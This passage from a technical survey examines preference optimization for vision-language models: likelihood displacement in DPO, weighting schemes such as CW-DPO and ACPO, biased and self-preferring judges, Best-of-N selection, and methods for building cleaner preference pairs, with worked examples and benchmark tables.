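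"Unintentional Unalignment: Likelihood Displacement in Direct Preference Optimization" shows that preference training can make the preferred answer less likely, even with a single prompt and one-token answers. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was mostly benign because variants such as "yes" took its place.

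Squeezing in the logits can't explain these results, because if each logit could move freely, the chosen word would always gain, as "grey" does in the second update in the table. In a real model, the logits are linked because each is the dot product of a word's output vector and the same hidden state. Training the model to prefer one word to another moves the hidden state along the difference between their vectors, so any third word whose vector points in that direction gains too.

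An invented example shows how this could happen with colours. Suppose each word's output vector contains a number for darkness, which is 0 for "white", 1 for "grey" and 3 for "black". Training on a pair in which "grey" is chosen and "white" is rejected moves the hidden state by 1 − 0 = 1 towards dark colours, which adds 0, 1 and 3 to the three logits. If the probabilities of "white", "grey" and "black" were 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10, they become 0.16, 0.27 and 0.57. "Grey" is now more likely than "white", as the loss requires, but it is less likely than before, and "black" is now the most likely of the three.

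For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of which pairs cause the most displacement. Let H be the sum of the model's hidden vectors over a response. Their centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

CHES = ⟨H_chosen, H_rejected⟩ − ‖H_chosen‖²,

where the first term is the inner product of the two sums and the second is the squared length of the chosen one. A higher score means a more similar pair. They trained three models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores, and the groups with higher scores always lost more probability on their chosen responses. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the loss. An image dataset in which the responses differ by one word is therefore not bound to cause displacement, but it is worth checking.

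In the most serious example, Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. For more than 70 per cent of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so training penalized one refusal in favour of another. Training on only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop. These models were all text-only. Razin and colleagues also suggest that displacement is often benign in ordinary instruction-following, where DPO has worked well.

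### Correct words in a rejected response

A rejected description usually contains many true words. The effects of words before the first difference between the two responses cancel, but the effects of later words do not, because those words follow different text. Suppose the chosen response says "a grey fence" and the rejected one says "a blue fence". The word "fence" is right in both. If the model gives it a probability of 0.90 after "grey" and 0.60 after "blue", the chosen response pushes its logit up by 1 − 0.90 = 0.10 and the rejected response pushes its logit down by 1 − 0.60 = 0.40, before both are multiplied by the common weight.

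If the network treated the two contexts as identical, the net push on "fence" would be −0.30. They are only similar, so some of the penalty stays specific to "blue fence". Even so, the imbalance can reduce support for a true word in a pair that developers built to correct something else. This is more likely when the false colour is unusual, because the words after it are often less predictable too.

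A long rejected description may get a colour wrong in its first sentence and then give a dozen accurate details, which the loss also penalizes. Huang and colleagues argue that this matters especially for vision-language models, because their chosen and rejected responses often name the same visible objects. On their account, the model learns to assign less probability to words that the image supports and relies more on its language prior. They call this visual anchor collapse. Their measurements are consistent with this explanation but do not track individual accurate words through training.

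### Weighting negatives by how easy they are

Two methods for vision-language models try to limit the damage by reducing the weight of the rejected response alone. The first is cooling-weighted DPO, or CW-DPO, which Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, designed to suppress easy negatives. Let ℓ be the average log-probability per token of the rejected response. The weight and the loss are

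w = σ( (ℓ − ℓ_floor) / τ ),

L = −log σ( β(Δ_chosen − w · Δ_rejected) ),

where each Δ is the log of the response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. Training treats w as a constant within each update, so the gradient of the rejected response shrinks by the factor w. With the default settings, ℓ_floor = −3 and τ = 1, the weight is 0.88 for ℓ = −1, 0.50 for ℓ = −3 and 0.05 for ℓ = −6. As w approaches zero, only the term for the chosen response remains, and the loss becomes the margin term that Chen and Li added to DPO.

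Unlike DPO's own weight, w depends on how likely the rejected response is now. But it averages over the whole response, so one very unlikely word barely affects it. If "blue" in "Two brown horses stand beside a blue fence" has a probability of 0.001 and each of the other seven words has a log-probability of −0.5, the weight is 0.85. Replacing "blue" with "white", at a probability of 0.30, raises the weight to 0.92. The method would treat both descriptions as hard negatives, although the false colour in the first is an easy negative.

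Before this stage, Zhang and colleagues fine-tune the model with an extra penalty:

L = −log π(y_chosen) + λ · max( 0, C + log π(y_rejected) ).

Their formula lowers the probability of rejected responses, although they say it keeps that probability from falling too far. The penalty is active only when −log π(y_rejected) is below C, so it limits how probable a rejected response can be but does not protect one that is already improbable. Ren and Sutherland's preparatory stage instead raises the probability of rejected responses.

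Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-72B using rejected captions that a GPT-4 model made by slightly altering correct ones. In the table, CIDEr measures how closely a caption's wording matches human captions. MMMU and MMBench are general tests, with accuracy given in per cent.

| Training | CIDEr on COCO | MMMU | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 128.8 | 70.2 | 84.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 136.5 | 71.8 | 86.2 |
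| DPO | 136.9 | 71.1 | 84.9 |
| CW-DPO | 142.6 | 74.6 | 89.6 |
| CW-DPO with a fixed weight | 141.5 | 73.6 | 88.3 |
| CW-DPO without the first stage | 137.6 | 71.8 | 86.3 |
| CW-DPO's first stage only | 140.7 | 72.9 | 86.7 |
| CW-DPO with very easy negatives included | 137.4 | 73.4 | 87.4 |

The ablations don't support the abstract's claim that the cooling weight is the main source of the gains. Fixing the weight lowers CIDEr by only 1.1 points, while leaving out the first stage lowers it by 5.0. Including the very easy negatives, which the full method filters out, lowers CIDEr by 5.2 points, to below the score without a preference stage. This is the paper's best evidence that easy negatives do harm. It also suggests that filtering matters more than gradual weighting, since an effective cooling weight should have suppressed those negatives.

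The training measurements are consistent with the squeezing effect. After ordinary DPO, the most likely token often had a probability above 80 per cent, compared with 50 to 60 per cent after CW-DPO. The error in the model's stated confidence rose from 0.12 to 0.25 with DPO and settled between 0.08 and 0.10 with CW-DPO. But none of the tests measures hallucination directly. A caption can match human wording better and still get a colour wrong, so the results do not show that reducing easy negatives reduces false attributes.

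### Easing the penalty once the gap is large

Huang and colleagues' method, ACPO, reduces the penalty on a rejected response when the pair is already well separated. With r for the implicit reward and |y| for the number of tokens in a response, the loss is

L = −log σ( r_chosen − α · r_rejected ),

α = ( r_chosen − δ(|y_chosen| + |y_rejected|) ) / r_rejected.

Training again treats α as a constant. In the experiments, δ was 0.1 and α was limited to the range 0.3 to 0.95. For two responses of 10 tokens each, the target gap is 0.1 × 20 = 2. If the chosen reward is 0.5 and the rejected reward is −1, α would be 1.5, so the upper limit reduces it to 0.95. If the rejected reward falls to −3, α is 0.5 and the penalty on the rejected response is half as strong.

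If the coefficient is computed separately for each pair, as the formula is written, the easing can matter only for short answers. Whenever α lies between its limits, the difference inside σ equals the target, so the weight on both responses is σ(−target). This is 0.12 for the two short answers. For two descriptions of 100 tokens, the target is 20 and the weight is about two in a billion, so both gradients have practically vanished before α starts to fall. For long descriptions with a negative rejected reward, ACPO therefore differs from DPO mainly in its upper limit of 0.95.

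Another odd case can occur early in training, when the rejected response has become slightly more likely than under the reference model. Its reward is then positive, and α is negative until the chosen reward reaches the target. The lower limit raises α to 0.3, so the penalty is weakest when the rejected response is becoming more likely.

Huang and colleagues trained InternVL3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on about 320,000 pairs. The data are proprietary, so outsiders cannot check how many pairs were easy, mislabelled or nearly identical. For descriptive tasks, GPT-4o generated the chosen responses, and a fine-tuned version of the model itself generated the rejected ones, sometimes without the image as input.

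The reward curves are the central evidence. With DPO, the average reward for chosen responses rose at first, then declined to about +2, while the average for rejected responses fell to about −25. With ACPO, they ended near +10 and −20, a similar gap, but ACPO kept the chosen responses much more likely than DPO did.

The DPO curve that Huang and colleagues describe as likelihood displacement doesn't meet Razin and colleagues' definition, at least on average. The chosen responses had an average reward of +2, which is above zero, so they were still more likely than before training, and only the later part of the curve shows a decline. Many individual pairs could still have a chosen response that lost probability. The curves also fit poorly with the claim that DPO pushes rejected responses down without limit. At a gap of 27, a pair's weight is about two in a trillion, so any further drift must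 come from other pairs with smaller gaps.

The POPE scores for yes-or-no questions about objects were:

| Training | InternVL3-14B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.48 | 88.80 |
| DPO | 86.89 | 86.85 |
| DPO-Shift | 89.00 | 86.87 |
| ACPO | 89.22 | 89.32 |

DPO made both models worse at recognizing which objects were present, and ACPO made them slightly better. On MM-IFEval, which tests how well models follow instructions, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 0.480 before training, 0.500 after DPO and 0.570 after ACPO.

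In the ablation, fixing α at 1 gives a POPE score of 86.89, but this setting is equivalent to DPO. DPO-Shift is a more useful comparison because it adjusts the loss by a fixed amount. With the larger model, it comes within 0.22 points of ACPO, so the changing coefficient can explain little of ACPO's gain there. With the smaller model, the difference is 2.45 points. Removing the length adjustment lowered the larger model's POPE score to 88.51 and its MMBench score from 0.830 to 0.808. Huang and colleagues report that ACPO's gains over DPO on the main hallucination tests are statistically significant, but they resampled the test questions and did not repeat the training.

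### Why rejected responses often still help

DPO reduces hallucination on many tests, and the experiments by Alqahtani and colleagues and by Chen and Li showed this for invented objects, so not every penalty strengthens the language prior. However, most other kinds of error increased in Chen and Li's test. Possible reasons include amplification of the language prior, copied wording and the counting rules.

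DPO also limits its own updates, since the weight σ(−d) falls as the gap d grows. The weight falls slowly when the responses differ in one word and β is small. At β = 0.1, making the chosen word a thousand times more likely relative to the rejected one lowers σ(−d) only from 0.50 to 0.33. When long responses differ in many places, the changes add up and the weight falls much sooner.

A hard negative also identifies the particular error that the model is about to make, such as "white fence", whereas a chosen response with "grey fence" only raises the probability of one true statement. This is consistent with MBPO's better results with adversarial images than with random noise. The best negative is therefore a response that has high probability under the model but contradicts the image.

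That advice is in tension with Razin and colleagues' finding that similar responses cause displacement. Pairing "grey fence" with "white fence" provides a hard negative, but the two responses may also be very similar. These properties are separate, though, and developers can watch for the harmful combination by tracking the probabilities of the chosen response and its main false alternatives. For the fence, they would record the probabilities of "grey", "white" and "blue" at the same position, given the photograph, before and after training. Neither CW-DPO nor ACPO includes such a test for attributes.

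### Negative samples in online reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning also penalizes responses. GRPO, for example, makes answers less likely when they score below their group's average. The model has just written these answers, so very easy negatives should be rare. But a long, low-scoring answer can still contain many correct words, and its single low reward penalizes them all.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) extends the analysis of DPO to GRPO and identifies lazy likelihood displacement, an effect that concerns how much a model's confidence in correct answers changes after an update. Ren's remedy estimates how the tokens in incorrect answers influence the correct ones, and marks the tokens that training should not penalize. It improved average results on mathematics tests for several Qwen2.5 language models. The same idea could protect "two brown horses" in a description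 that gets only the fence wrong. However, software can check the answers to mathematics problems, while a description needs a judge that can tell which of its words are false.

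## How biased judges affect the next round of training data

Developers who train a model on its own descriptions usually have another model, the judge, rank them. The model being trained, called the policy, writes several answers to each prompt. The judge can be a reward model or a vision-language model prompted to compare answers. Developers turn its rankings into new preference pairs, and the policy trains on these pairs before writing the next batch. The judge's mistakes therefore affect both the current labels and the answers it ranks later.

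### One round with a biased judge

Suppose the policy calls the grey fence white in 30 per cent of its answers and grey in the rest, and developers draw two answers for each pair. Both say "white" in 9 per cent of pairs and both say "grey" in 49 per cent. In the other 42 per cent the judge has to choose between the colours. If it picks "white" in 70 per cent of those, the share of chosen answers with a white fence is

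0.09 + 0.42 × 0.70 = 0.384.

The error occurs in 30 per cent of the samples but in 38 per cent of the chosen answers and only 22 per cent of the rejected ones. With p for the error's share among the samples and g for the chance that the judge picks the false colour when the two answers differ,

share among chosen answers − p = p(1 − p)(2g − 1).

The error gains ground whenever g is above one half. How well the judge does on other subjects doesn't enter the formula.

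If the next policy reproduced the colours in the chosen answers, the share of white fences would rise from 30 per cent to 38, 48 and 58 per cent over three rounds. DPO could raise it much more in one round. When 70 per cent of the labels favour "white", the implicit rewards end up differing by log(0.7 / 0.3), or 0.85. At β = 0.1, this difference multiplies the odds of "white" by about 4,800. Training normally stops well before that point, but it still raises the odds.

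### How often judges pick the accurate answer

Li, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *VL-RewardBench*, collected 1,250 pairs to test judges, 749 of them about hallucination. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) covers a wider range of skills, including knowledge, coding and safety. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Its last row is for the largest linear head that Li and colleagues trained on edited captions for *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*.

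| Judge | VL-RewardBench, hallucination pairs | Multimodal RewardBench, overall |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.5 | 72.0 |
| GPT-4o | 67.6 | 71.5 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 57.3 | 62.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55.0 | 72.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 19.1 | – |
| Linear head on Qwen3-VL-32B (2026) | 81.0 | 73.3 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet ties for the best published score on the broad benchmark but scores barely above chance on the hallucination pairs, so a judge with a high overall score can still be poor at judging hallucinations. The linear head's 73.3 per cent was measured only on the publicly released pairs, on which GPT-4o scores 72.8 per cent.

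The low scores on VL-RewardBench partly reflect how its developers chose the pairs. They kept pairs that four small models consistently misjudged, and people then verified the labels. Qwen2-VL-7B was one of the four, so its low score of 19.1 per cent was almost guaranteed. On randomly drawn pairs, the Gemini models scored above 95 per cent. But Qwen2-VL-72B, which was not used in the selection, scored only 32.8 per cent, far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so it must share many of the smaller models' errors.

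Asking such a judge several times doesn't reliably help. GPT-4o's average accuracy rose from 60.3 to 62.7 per cent when it voted seven times instead of once, but Qwen2-VL-72B's fell by 1.7 points and Molmo-72B's by 2.6 when they voted five times instead of once. As with annotators who share a prior, voting cannot remove a mistake that the judge makes consistently.

The benchmarks provide little evidence about colour. Among VL-RewardBench's labelled errors, 531 concern whether an object exists, 60 concern counting and 69 concern other visual attributes. An accuracy near 50 per cent on those 69 pairs has a standard error of about six points. MMRB2, the successor to Multimodal RewardBench, tests image generation, image editing, answers that mix text and images, and reasoning. Qwen3-VL-32B, prompted as a judge, averaged 64.6 per cent on it, against 59.7 for GPT-4o, but these scores do not measure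 how well either model would spot a wrong colour in a description.

### Judging without the image

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges without the image. Their accuracy on VL-RewardBench fell by only 1.9 to 4.0 points, with GPT-4o, for example, dropping from 61.1 to 57.9 per cent. On another benchmark, MLLM-as-a-Judge, two of the six did slightly better without the image.

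The conclusion that judges barely use images is too strong, because the test measures only the net change in accuracy. If the image corrected 10 per cent of a judge's decisions and made another 7 per cent wrong, accuracy would rise by only three points, even though the image had changed 17 per cent of the decisions. Counting the changed decisions would show how much the judge uses the image, whether well or badly.

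In a second test, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o mark the more informative answer in each pair, the one with more detail, depth and help, without seeing the image. Each judge was more accurate when people had preferred that answer than when they had preferred the other one, by more than 30 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and more than 50 for the other judges. In one pair, the judge chose an answer that invented a name for a park and claimed that the name was inscribed on the bench. When asked directly, the same model correctly replied that the image did not show the name. Longer answers explain only part of the gap. After Zou and colleagues equalized the lengths, GPT-4o's gap on MLLM-as-a-Judge fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points.

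A judge biased towards detail favours "two horses beside a white fence" over "two horses beside a fence", even when the fence is not white. This bias has no obvious effect when one answer says "grey" and the other "white", because both are equally detailed. An error in that case more likely comes from a language prior that the judge shares with the policy, such as the expectation that fences are white. A training cycle can therefore reward models both for adding colours and for choosing the expected ones.

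*MM-JudgeBias* (2026) compares judgements of text alone with judgements of text with a blank or unnecessary image added. This separates the effect of having any image in the input from the effect of the image's content.

### Preference for a model's own captions

A model that both writes and ranks answers may rate its own too highly, but its answers may also deserve high ratings. To distinguish the two cases, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 vision-language models each caption 4,500 images and then score all 54,000 captions (*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*). They put each judge's average scores on a common scale and measured how many standard deviations a model's score for its own captions was above the scores that the 12 judges gave the same captions.

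All 12 models rated their own captions above that average. InternVL2.5-8B had the highest value, 3.02 standard deviations, close to the maximum of about 3.3 possible with 12 judges. Its ratings therefore differed from those of nearly all the other judges, but the inflation may have been small, because a small difference becomes many standard deviations when the other judges agree closely. Koyama and colleagues also found mutual preference within some model families. For example, LLaVA-1.5 favoured captions by other LLaVA models, which they attribute to reused connectors and shared training data.

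Judges of written medical answers show a similar pattern. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges ranked their own family's answers an average of 1.27 places higher than judges from other families ranked the same answers. But that average includes each judge's ranking of its own answers, so the family effect could be mostly self-preference.

Koyama and colleagues suspect that judges favour text to which they assign a high probability. If so, the policy could write "white fence" because it is probable, and a related model could then rank it highly for the same reason. Neither study tests whether judges are especially lenient towards false attributes written by models from their own family.

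Some developers use judges that are related to each other or to the model being trained. For *MindGPT-4ov* (2025), a team at the carmaker Li Auto kept a synthetic question only if at least two of three judges accepted it. The judges were GPT-4o, GPT-5 and a large Qwen3-VL model. Some versions of MindGPT-4ov are based on Qwen3-VL, and two of the judges were from OpenAI, so the panel was less independent than three unrelated models would be.

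### Choosing the best of 16 answers

Many pipelines sample more than two answers and keep the one with the highest score, a method called Best-of-N. Sampling more answers makes it more likely that at least one matches a biased judge's preference. If the policy describes a fence as white in 30 per cent of its answers and the judge always scores those answers higher, 99.7 per cent of the answers chosen from groups of 16 will describe the fence as white.

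Li and colleagues used Best-of-N to check whether a reward model's benchmark score predicts its usefulness. Qwen3-VL models with 2 and 8 billion parameters wrote 16 captions for each COCO image, with two sets of prompts. The table gives the percentage of selected captions that contained an invented object. "Greedy" is the single caption a Qwen3-VL model writes by always taking the most likely next word, and the last column shows the result of perfect selection.

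| Captions | Greedy | Head trained on edited captions (8B) | Head trained on checked errors (2B) | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prompts, 2B policy | 34.6 | 37.6 | 31.2 | 6.6 |
| First prompts, 8B policy | 37.4 | 40.0 | 33.2 | 9.0 |
| Second prompts, 2B policy | 36.2 | 39.6 | 29.4 | 5.6 |
| Second prompts, 8B policy | 40.2 | 41.4 | 34.4 | 9.4 |

The head trained on edited captions scored 76.5 per cent on VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs, but it usually failed to pick a caption without an invented object, even though one was nearly always available. Its choices were slightly worse than the greedy captions in all four tests. Benchmark rank also failed to predict usefulness on 500 difficult questions about COCO images. The 8B head was a better judge than the 2B head on VL-RewardBench, but when the 8B policy wrote the answers, the 8B head's choices were correct 74.0 per cent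 of the time and the 2B head's 77.6 per cent. Choosing the answer to which the 2B model assigned the highest probability, which requires no reward training, reached 76.0 per cent.

*VL-RewardBench*, by Li and colleagues, by contrast reports a correlation above 0.9 between a judge's accuracy on the benchmark and the gains from using that judge for Best-of-8 selection. With GPT-4o as the judge, LLaVA-OneVision-7B's accuracy on MMMU-Pro rose from 35.7 to 52.5 per cent. But the correlation is based on six judges of very different ability, and VL-RewardBench draws some of its pairs from MMMU-Pro. A strong judge can also answer an MMMU-Pro question itself and then look for the candidate that matches. The two results are compatible if the benchmark separates strong judges from weak ones but cannot rank similar reward models for captioning.

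Selection can work for descriptions too. In *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding*, Mañas, D'Oro and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on pairs from RLHF-V, POVID and two other datasets. LLaVA-1.5-7B then wrote 30 candidates for each sentence, and the reward model picked one before the next sentence began. The share of mentioned objects that were invented fell from 15.1 to 4.5 per cent. Recall also fell, from 81.3 to 76.0 per cent, though the descriptions became slightly longer. The reward model agreed with only 68 per cent of the VLFeedback labels they tested it on, which again suggests that a model with middling accuracy can still make useful selections. Choosing sentence by sentence may also have stopped early errors from causing later ones.

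### Retraining on checked errors

The reward head in the table that improved on greedy captions was trained on the policy's own mistakes. Li and colleagues retrained it on 3,462 pairs of answers that Qwen3-VL had written to the same prompts, one right and one wrong. About 30 per cent of the pairs were captions, which they labelled using CHAIR, a check for invented objects. The rest were answers to questions with a known solution. Across the four tests, the share of captions with an invented object was 5.1 percentage points lower than for greedy captions (95 per cent confidence interval 3.1 to 7.1). When they left the second set of prompts out of training, captions for those prompts still improved by 4.1 points.

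CHAIR supplied both the training labels and the test score, so the measured gain applies only to invented objects, and the head may have learned to prefer captions that mention fewer objects.

The retrained head's accuracy on VL-RewardBench dropped from 67.9 to 61.5 per cent. The paper's abstract says that the head scored lower on every reward benchmark, but its accuracy on MMRB2's reasoning pairs rose slightly, from 53.3 to 53.9 per cent. With the 4-billion-parameter model, further training on checked errors raised the VL-RewardBench score from 68.0 to 69.0 per cent. So better selection sometimes, but not always, comes with a lower benchmark score.

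All of this changed the reward head but not the policy. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues trained the 2B policy for one round of DPO on three sets of its own answers. Before training, 44.6 per cent of its captions contained an invented object. The rate fell to 41.4 per cent after training on checked pairs, 39.0 per cent with pairs picked by the 8B head, and 41.2 per cent with pairs labelled at random. With only 500 captions, these differences could be due to chance, and the head's pairs also made captions 7 per cent shorter. Without the random pairs for comparison, the whole drop from 44.6 to 39.0 per cent would have seemed to come from the judge.

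### Errors over several rounds

The rise from 30 to 58 per cent in the fence example is a calculation, and the experiments by Li and colleagues cover only one round of retraining, so neither can show whether errors accumulate in practice.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) argue that a related problem can arise within training. Some methods use the model being trained to measure how strongly each word's probability depends on the image, then give more weight to the words that depend on it strongly. The model therefore gets better at details it already sees and neglects those it misses, which they call "self-referential bias". If blurring the photograph barely changes the probability of "grey", such a method gives "grey" little weight, although that is the word the model most needs to learn.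 The argument is plausible, but it concerns how words are weighted and does not measure how false labels spread from one round to the next.

Self-generated feedback can also reduce hallucination, as it did when OmniLMM labelled its own answers for RLAIF-V by answering separate questions about the image.

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, repeat the cycle without any outside judge during preference training. In each round, the policy writes several answers and scores them with

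S = r_image − γ · max(0, r_text − r_image).

Here r_image is the average change in log-probability per token since the previous policy, given the image, and r_text is the same change without it. The answers with the highest and lowest scores form a pair. With γ = 1, an answer with r_image = 0.2 and r_text = 0.5 scores −0.1, because the formula penalizes answers whose log-probability has risen more without the image than with it. But an answer with 0.5 for both scores 0.5, even though the image contributes no more to it than before, so a growing preference for "white fence" could go unpenalized.

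Other parts of IRIS tie the labels to the image more firmly. The policy first trains on reference answers, so the first scores partly reflect what it learned from them. When a pair fails the quality filters, the reference answer can replace the chosen response. The loss also compares the original image with a damaged one. Li and colleagues report that on key hallucination measures, IRIS with 5,700 samples matched or beat methods that used more data and outside judges. They argue that imperfect answers are acceptable as long as the ranking is right more often than not. In the fence example, g must therefore stay below one half for grey fences.

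Zou, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reward Scoring*, use human labels to control a cycle in which a policy and a judge train together. Both start as copies of the same Qwen3-VL model and compare two existing answers. The policy attempts an improved version only if both models pick the answer that people preferred. The judge alone then decides whether the new version is better. Human labels therefore keep both models accurate on the existing answers, but no person checks details that the policy adds to the new version, such as an object's colour.

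## Ways to build cleaner pairs and limit the effect of bad ones

Developers can deal with false descriptions when writing the responses in a pair, checking them, or training on them. Most published methods reduce how often a model describes objects that aren't in the image. There is much less evidence that they also prevent errors about the attributes of real objects, such as calling a grey fence white.

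### Changing only the false fact

A model cannot learn to prefer one style over another if both responses have the same style. Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025) build their pairs on this principle in *VAPR*. They start from the 665,000 training examples of LLaVA-1.5 and remove those that don't suit the method, such as multiple-choice questions. They then sort the remaining 270,000 or so by keyword into ten kinds of task, including colour, size and counting. To make the VaPR dataset, they take 30,000 of these examples, keep the existing answer as the chosen response, and have GPT-4o edit a copy of it to make the rejected one.

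GPT-4o receives the question, the answer and instructions for that kind of task, but not the image. For a colour question, it must change only the colours, and the new ones must be realistic for the object. The prompt also lists colours that GPT-4o has recently overused and must not choose again. In one pair, a blue surfboard becomes orange and the rest of the sentence stays the same.

People checked 500 of the VaPR pairs and found that 97 per cent met the criteria. Turning one response in a pair into the other takes an average of 6 word changes in VaPR, 30 in POVID and 62 in RLAIF-V. The two responses differ in length by an average of 3 tokens in VaPR, 16 in POVID and 15 in RLAIF-V.

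Even so, VaPR contains a length cue. The rejected response is longer in 79 per cent of pairs, usually by about one token, so always picking the shorter response could give the right label for up to 79 per cent of pairs. The real figure may be lower, because the shares that Wadhawan and colleagues report for longer and shorter rejected responses add up to 100 per cent, with no ties, although single-word edits should produce many.

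The table shows percentage accuracy on three of the study's ten benchmarks. CV-Bench tests counting and spatial relations, and NaturalBench combines paired questions with paired images.

| Model | Training on VaPR | POPE | CV-Bench | NaturalBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (2023) | None | 85.9 | 62.1 | 12.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (2023) | Supervised fine-tuning | 83.1 | 59.5 | 12.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (2023) | DPO | 85.4 | 62.9 | 14.5 |
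| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None | 86.3 | 80.1 | 32.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Supervised fine-tuning | 82.8 | 69.4 | 23.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | DPO | 86.9 | 81.1 | 32.8 |

Supervised fine-tuning on the same dataset made both models worse, so Wadhawan and colleagues attribute the gains from DPO to the contrast between the two responses. But the gains are small, and none of the ten benchmarks counts false attributes in free descriptions. The method is at least cheap, since the trained models kept 99 per cent of the performance when the open model Qwen3-32B replaced GPT-4o as the editor.

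Editing without the image has two drawbacks. As with POVID, an error in the original answer stays in the chosen response, and the edit can reverse the pair by correcting that error in the rejected response. The list of forbidden colours also pushes the editor towards unusual ones, as in another example where a white living room becomes turquoise. A policy would rarely generate "turquoise" by mistake, so it is an easy negative and can cause the squeezing effect.

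### Checking pairs against the image

An object detector locates things in an image without having to write a fluent description, so it should be less prone to the errors that a language prior causes. Khayatan and colleagues used one, Grounding-DINO, to decide which objects were present in the photographs for their benchmark, HalluScope. They gave it the name of each candidate object, then counted the object as absent if it found no matching region and present if it found one with high confidence. A vision-language model decided the uncertain cases. This check removed the baseball cap that an earlier step had wrongly found in the baseball photograph.

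Preference data can go through a similar check. SENTINEL, a 2025 method, uses detectors to verify the policy's own answers. In *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs*, Nam and Jeong (2026) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B after training with SENTINEL. The model invented objects in 5.3 per cent of its Object HalBench descriptions, down from 51.3 per cent before training.

Checking whether an object is present does not catch a false colour. A detector that checks only for a fence would accept both "white fence" and "grey fence". Developers could prompt it with "white fence", but a high score might mean only that it had found a fence. They would first have to test it on fences of known colour.

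Nam and Jeong's own method, ViPSy, uses generated images to gather visual evidence:

1. The policy writes several captions for a photograph.
2. An image generator draws a new picture from each caption.
3. A judge, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, compares each new picture with the photograph and lists the objects that match. It then combines the lists into one cue.
4. The policy receives the photograph and the cue, and writes eight descriptions.
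5. The judge picks the description that fits the photograph best as the chosen response and a less accurate one as the rejected response.

DPO then trains the policy on these pairs without the cue. The extra images and comparisons add a lot of work to building the dataset but none to running the trained model.

If the policy describes the grey fence as white in every caption, all the generated pictures will show a white fence, so their agreement is not evidence that the colour is right. The judge can detect the difference from the photograph, but the cue mainly covers objects, so it may include the fence and omit its colour. The final choice between the eight descriptions can still favour "grey" if at least one of them uses that word and the judge identifies the colour correctly.

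Nam and Jeong also varied parts of the method. The scores below are averages of five hallucination measures from Object HalBench and AMBER for LLaVA-1.5-7B, so lower is better.

| How the pairs were made | Average score |
|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.24 |
| Policy's descriptions, no cue | 7.14 |
| Policy's descriptions, cue from cropped photographs | 4.76 |
| Policy's descriptions, cue from generated images | 3.72 |
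| Qwen2.5-VL-72B's descriptions, cue from generated images | 11.22 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B's descriptions, cue from generated images | 16.00 |

Letting the judge choose between the policy's own descriptions, without any cue, produced about 84 per cent of the improvement. Generated images were only about one point better than simple crops, which take far fewer resources to make.

Two other judges agreed with Qwen2.5-VL-72B on 98.4 and 95.8 per cent of its choices. Nam and Jeong infer that biases specific to one judge do not dominate the pairs. That is reasonable, but all three judges could still share a language prior.

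On newer policies, ViPSy lowered the average score much less, from 9.48 to 8.16 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 8.66 to 6.78 for InternVL3.5-8B. The main results also omit AMBER's Cover score, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from mentioning fewer objects. But LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on CV-Bench rose from 61.9 to 64.4 per cent, and mentioning fewer objects in descriptions would not explain that gain.

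### Correcting the policy's own answers

ViPSy worked much less well when stronger models wrote the descriptions. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* that DPO cannot learn from a chosen response that the policy would almost never have written, which could explain results like this. They call such a response off-policy, and call a response on-policy if the policy gives it a reasonable probability.

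Their first argument is about the penalty that keeps the policy close to the reference model:

KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) = Σ π_θ(y | x, v) · log( π_θ(y | x, v) / π_ref(y | x, v) ).

If the reference model's probability for a response approaches zero while the policy's stays above zero, that term grows without limit. Yang and colleagues conclude that the policy can never learn such a response.

A softmax model gives every response some probability, so "never" is too strong. If training raises a response's probability from 10⁻³⁰ to 0.01, its term in the sum is 0.01 × log(10²⁸), or about 0.64. At β = 0.1, that is a penalty of only 0.06 units of reward. Very small probabilities are also normal for long responses. A 100-token description in which each token has a probability of 0.6 has a total probability of less than 10⁻²², even though the policy could easily have written it.

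The second argument is more convincing. DPO's updates become weaker as the chosen response gains probability relative to its starting probability, even if it is still very unlikely. Suppose its probability rises from 10⁻³⁰ to 10⁻²⁰ and β is 0.1. Its implicit reward is then 2.3, and if the rejected response's probability hasn't changed, the pair's weight falls from 0.50 to 0.09. The pair will have little further effect on training, although the model would still practically never write the chosen response.

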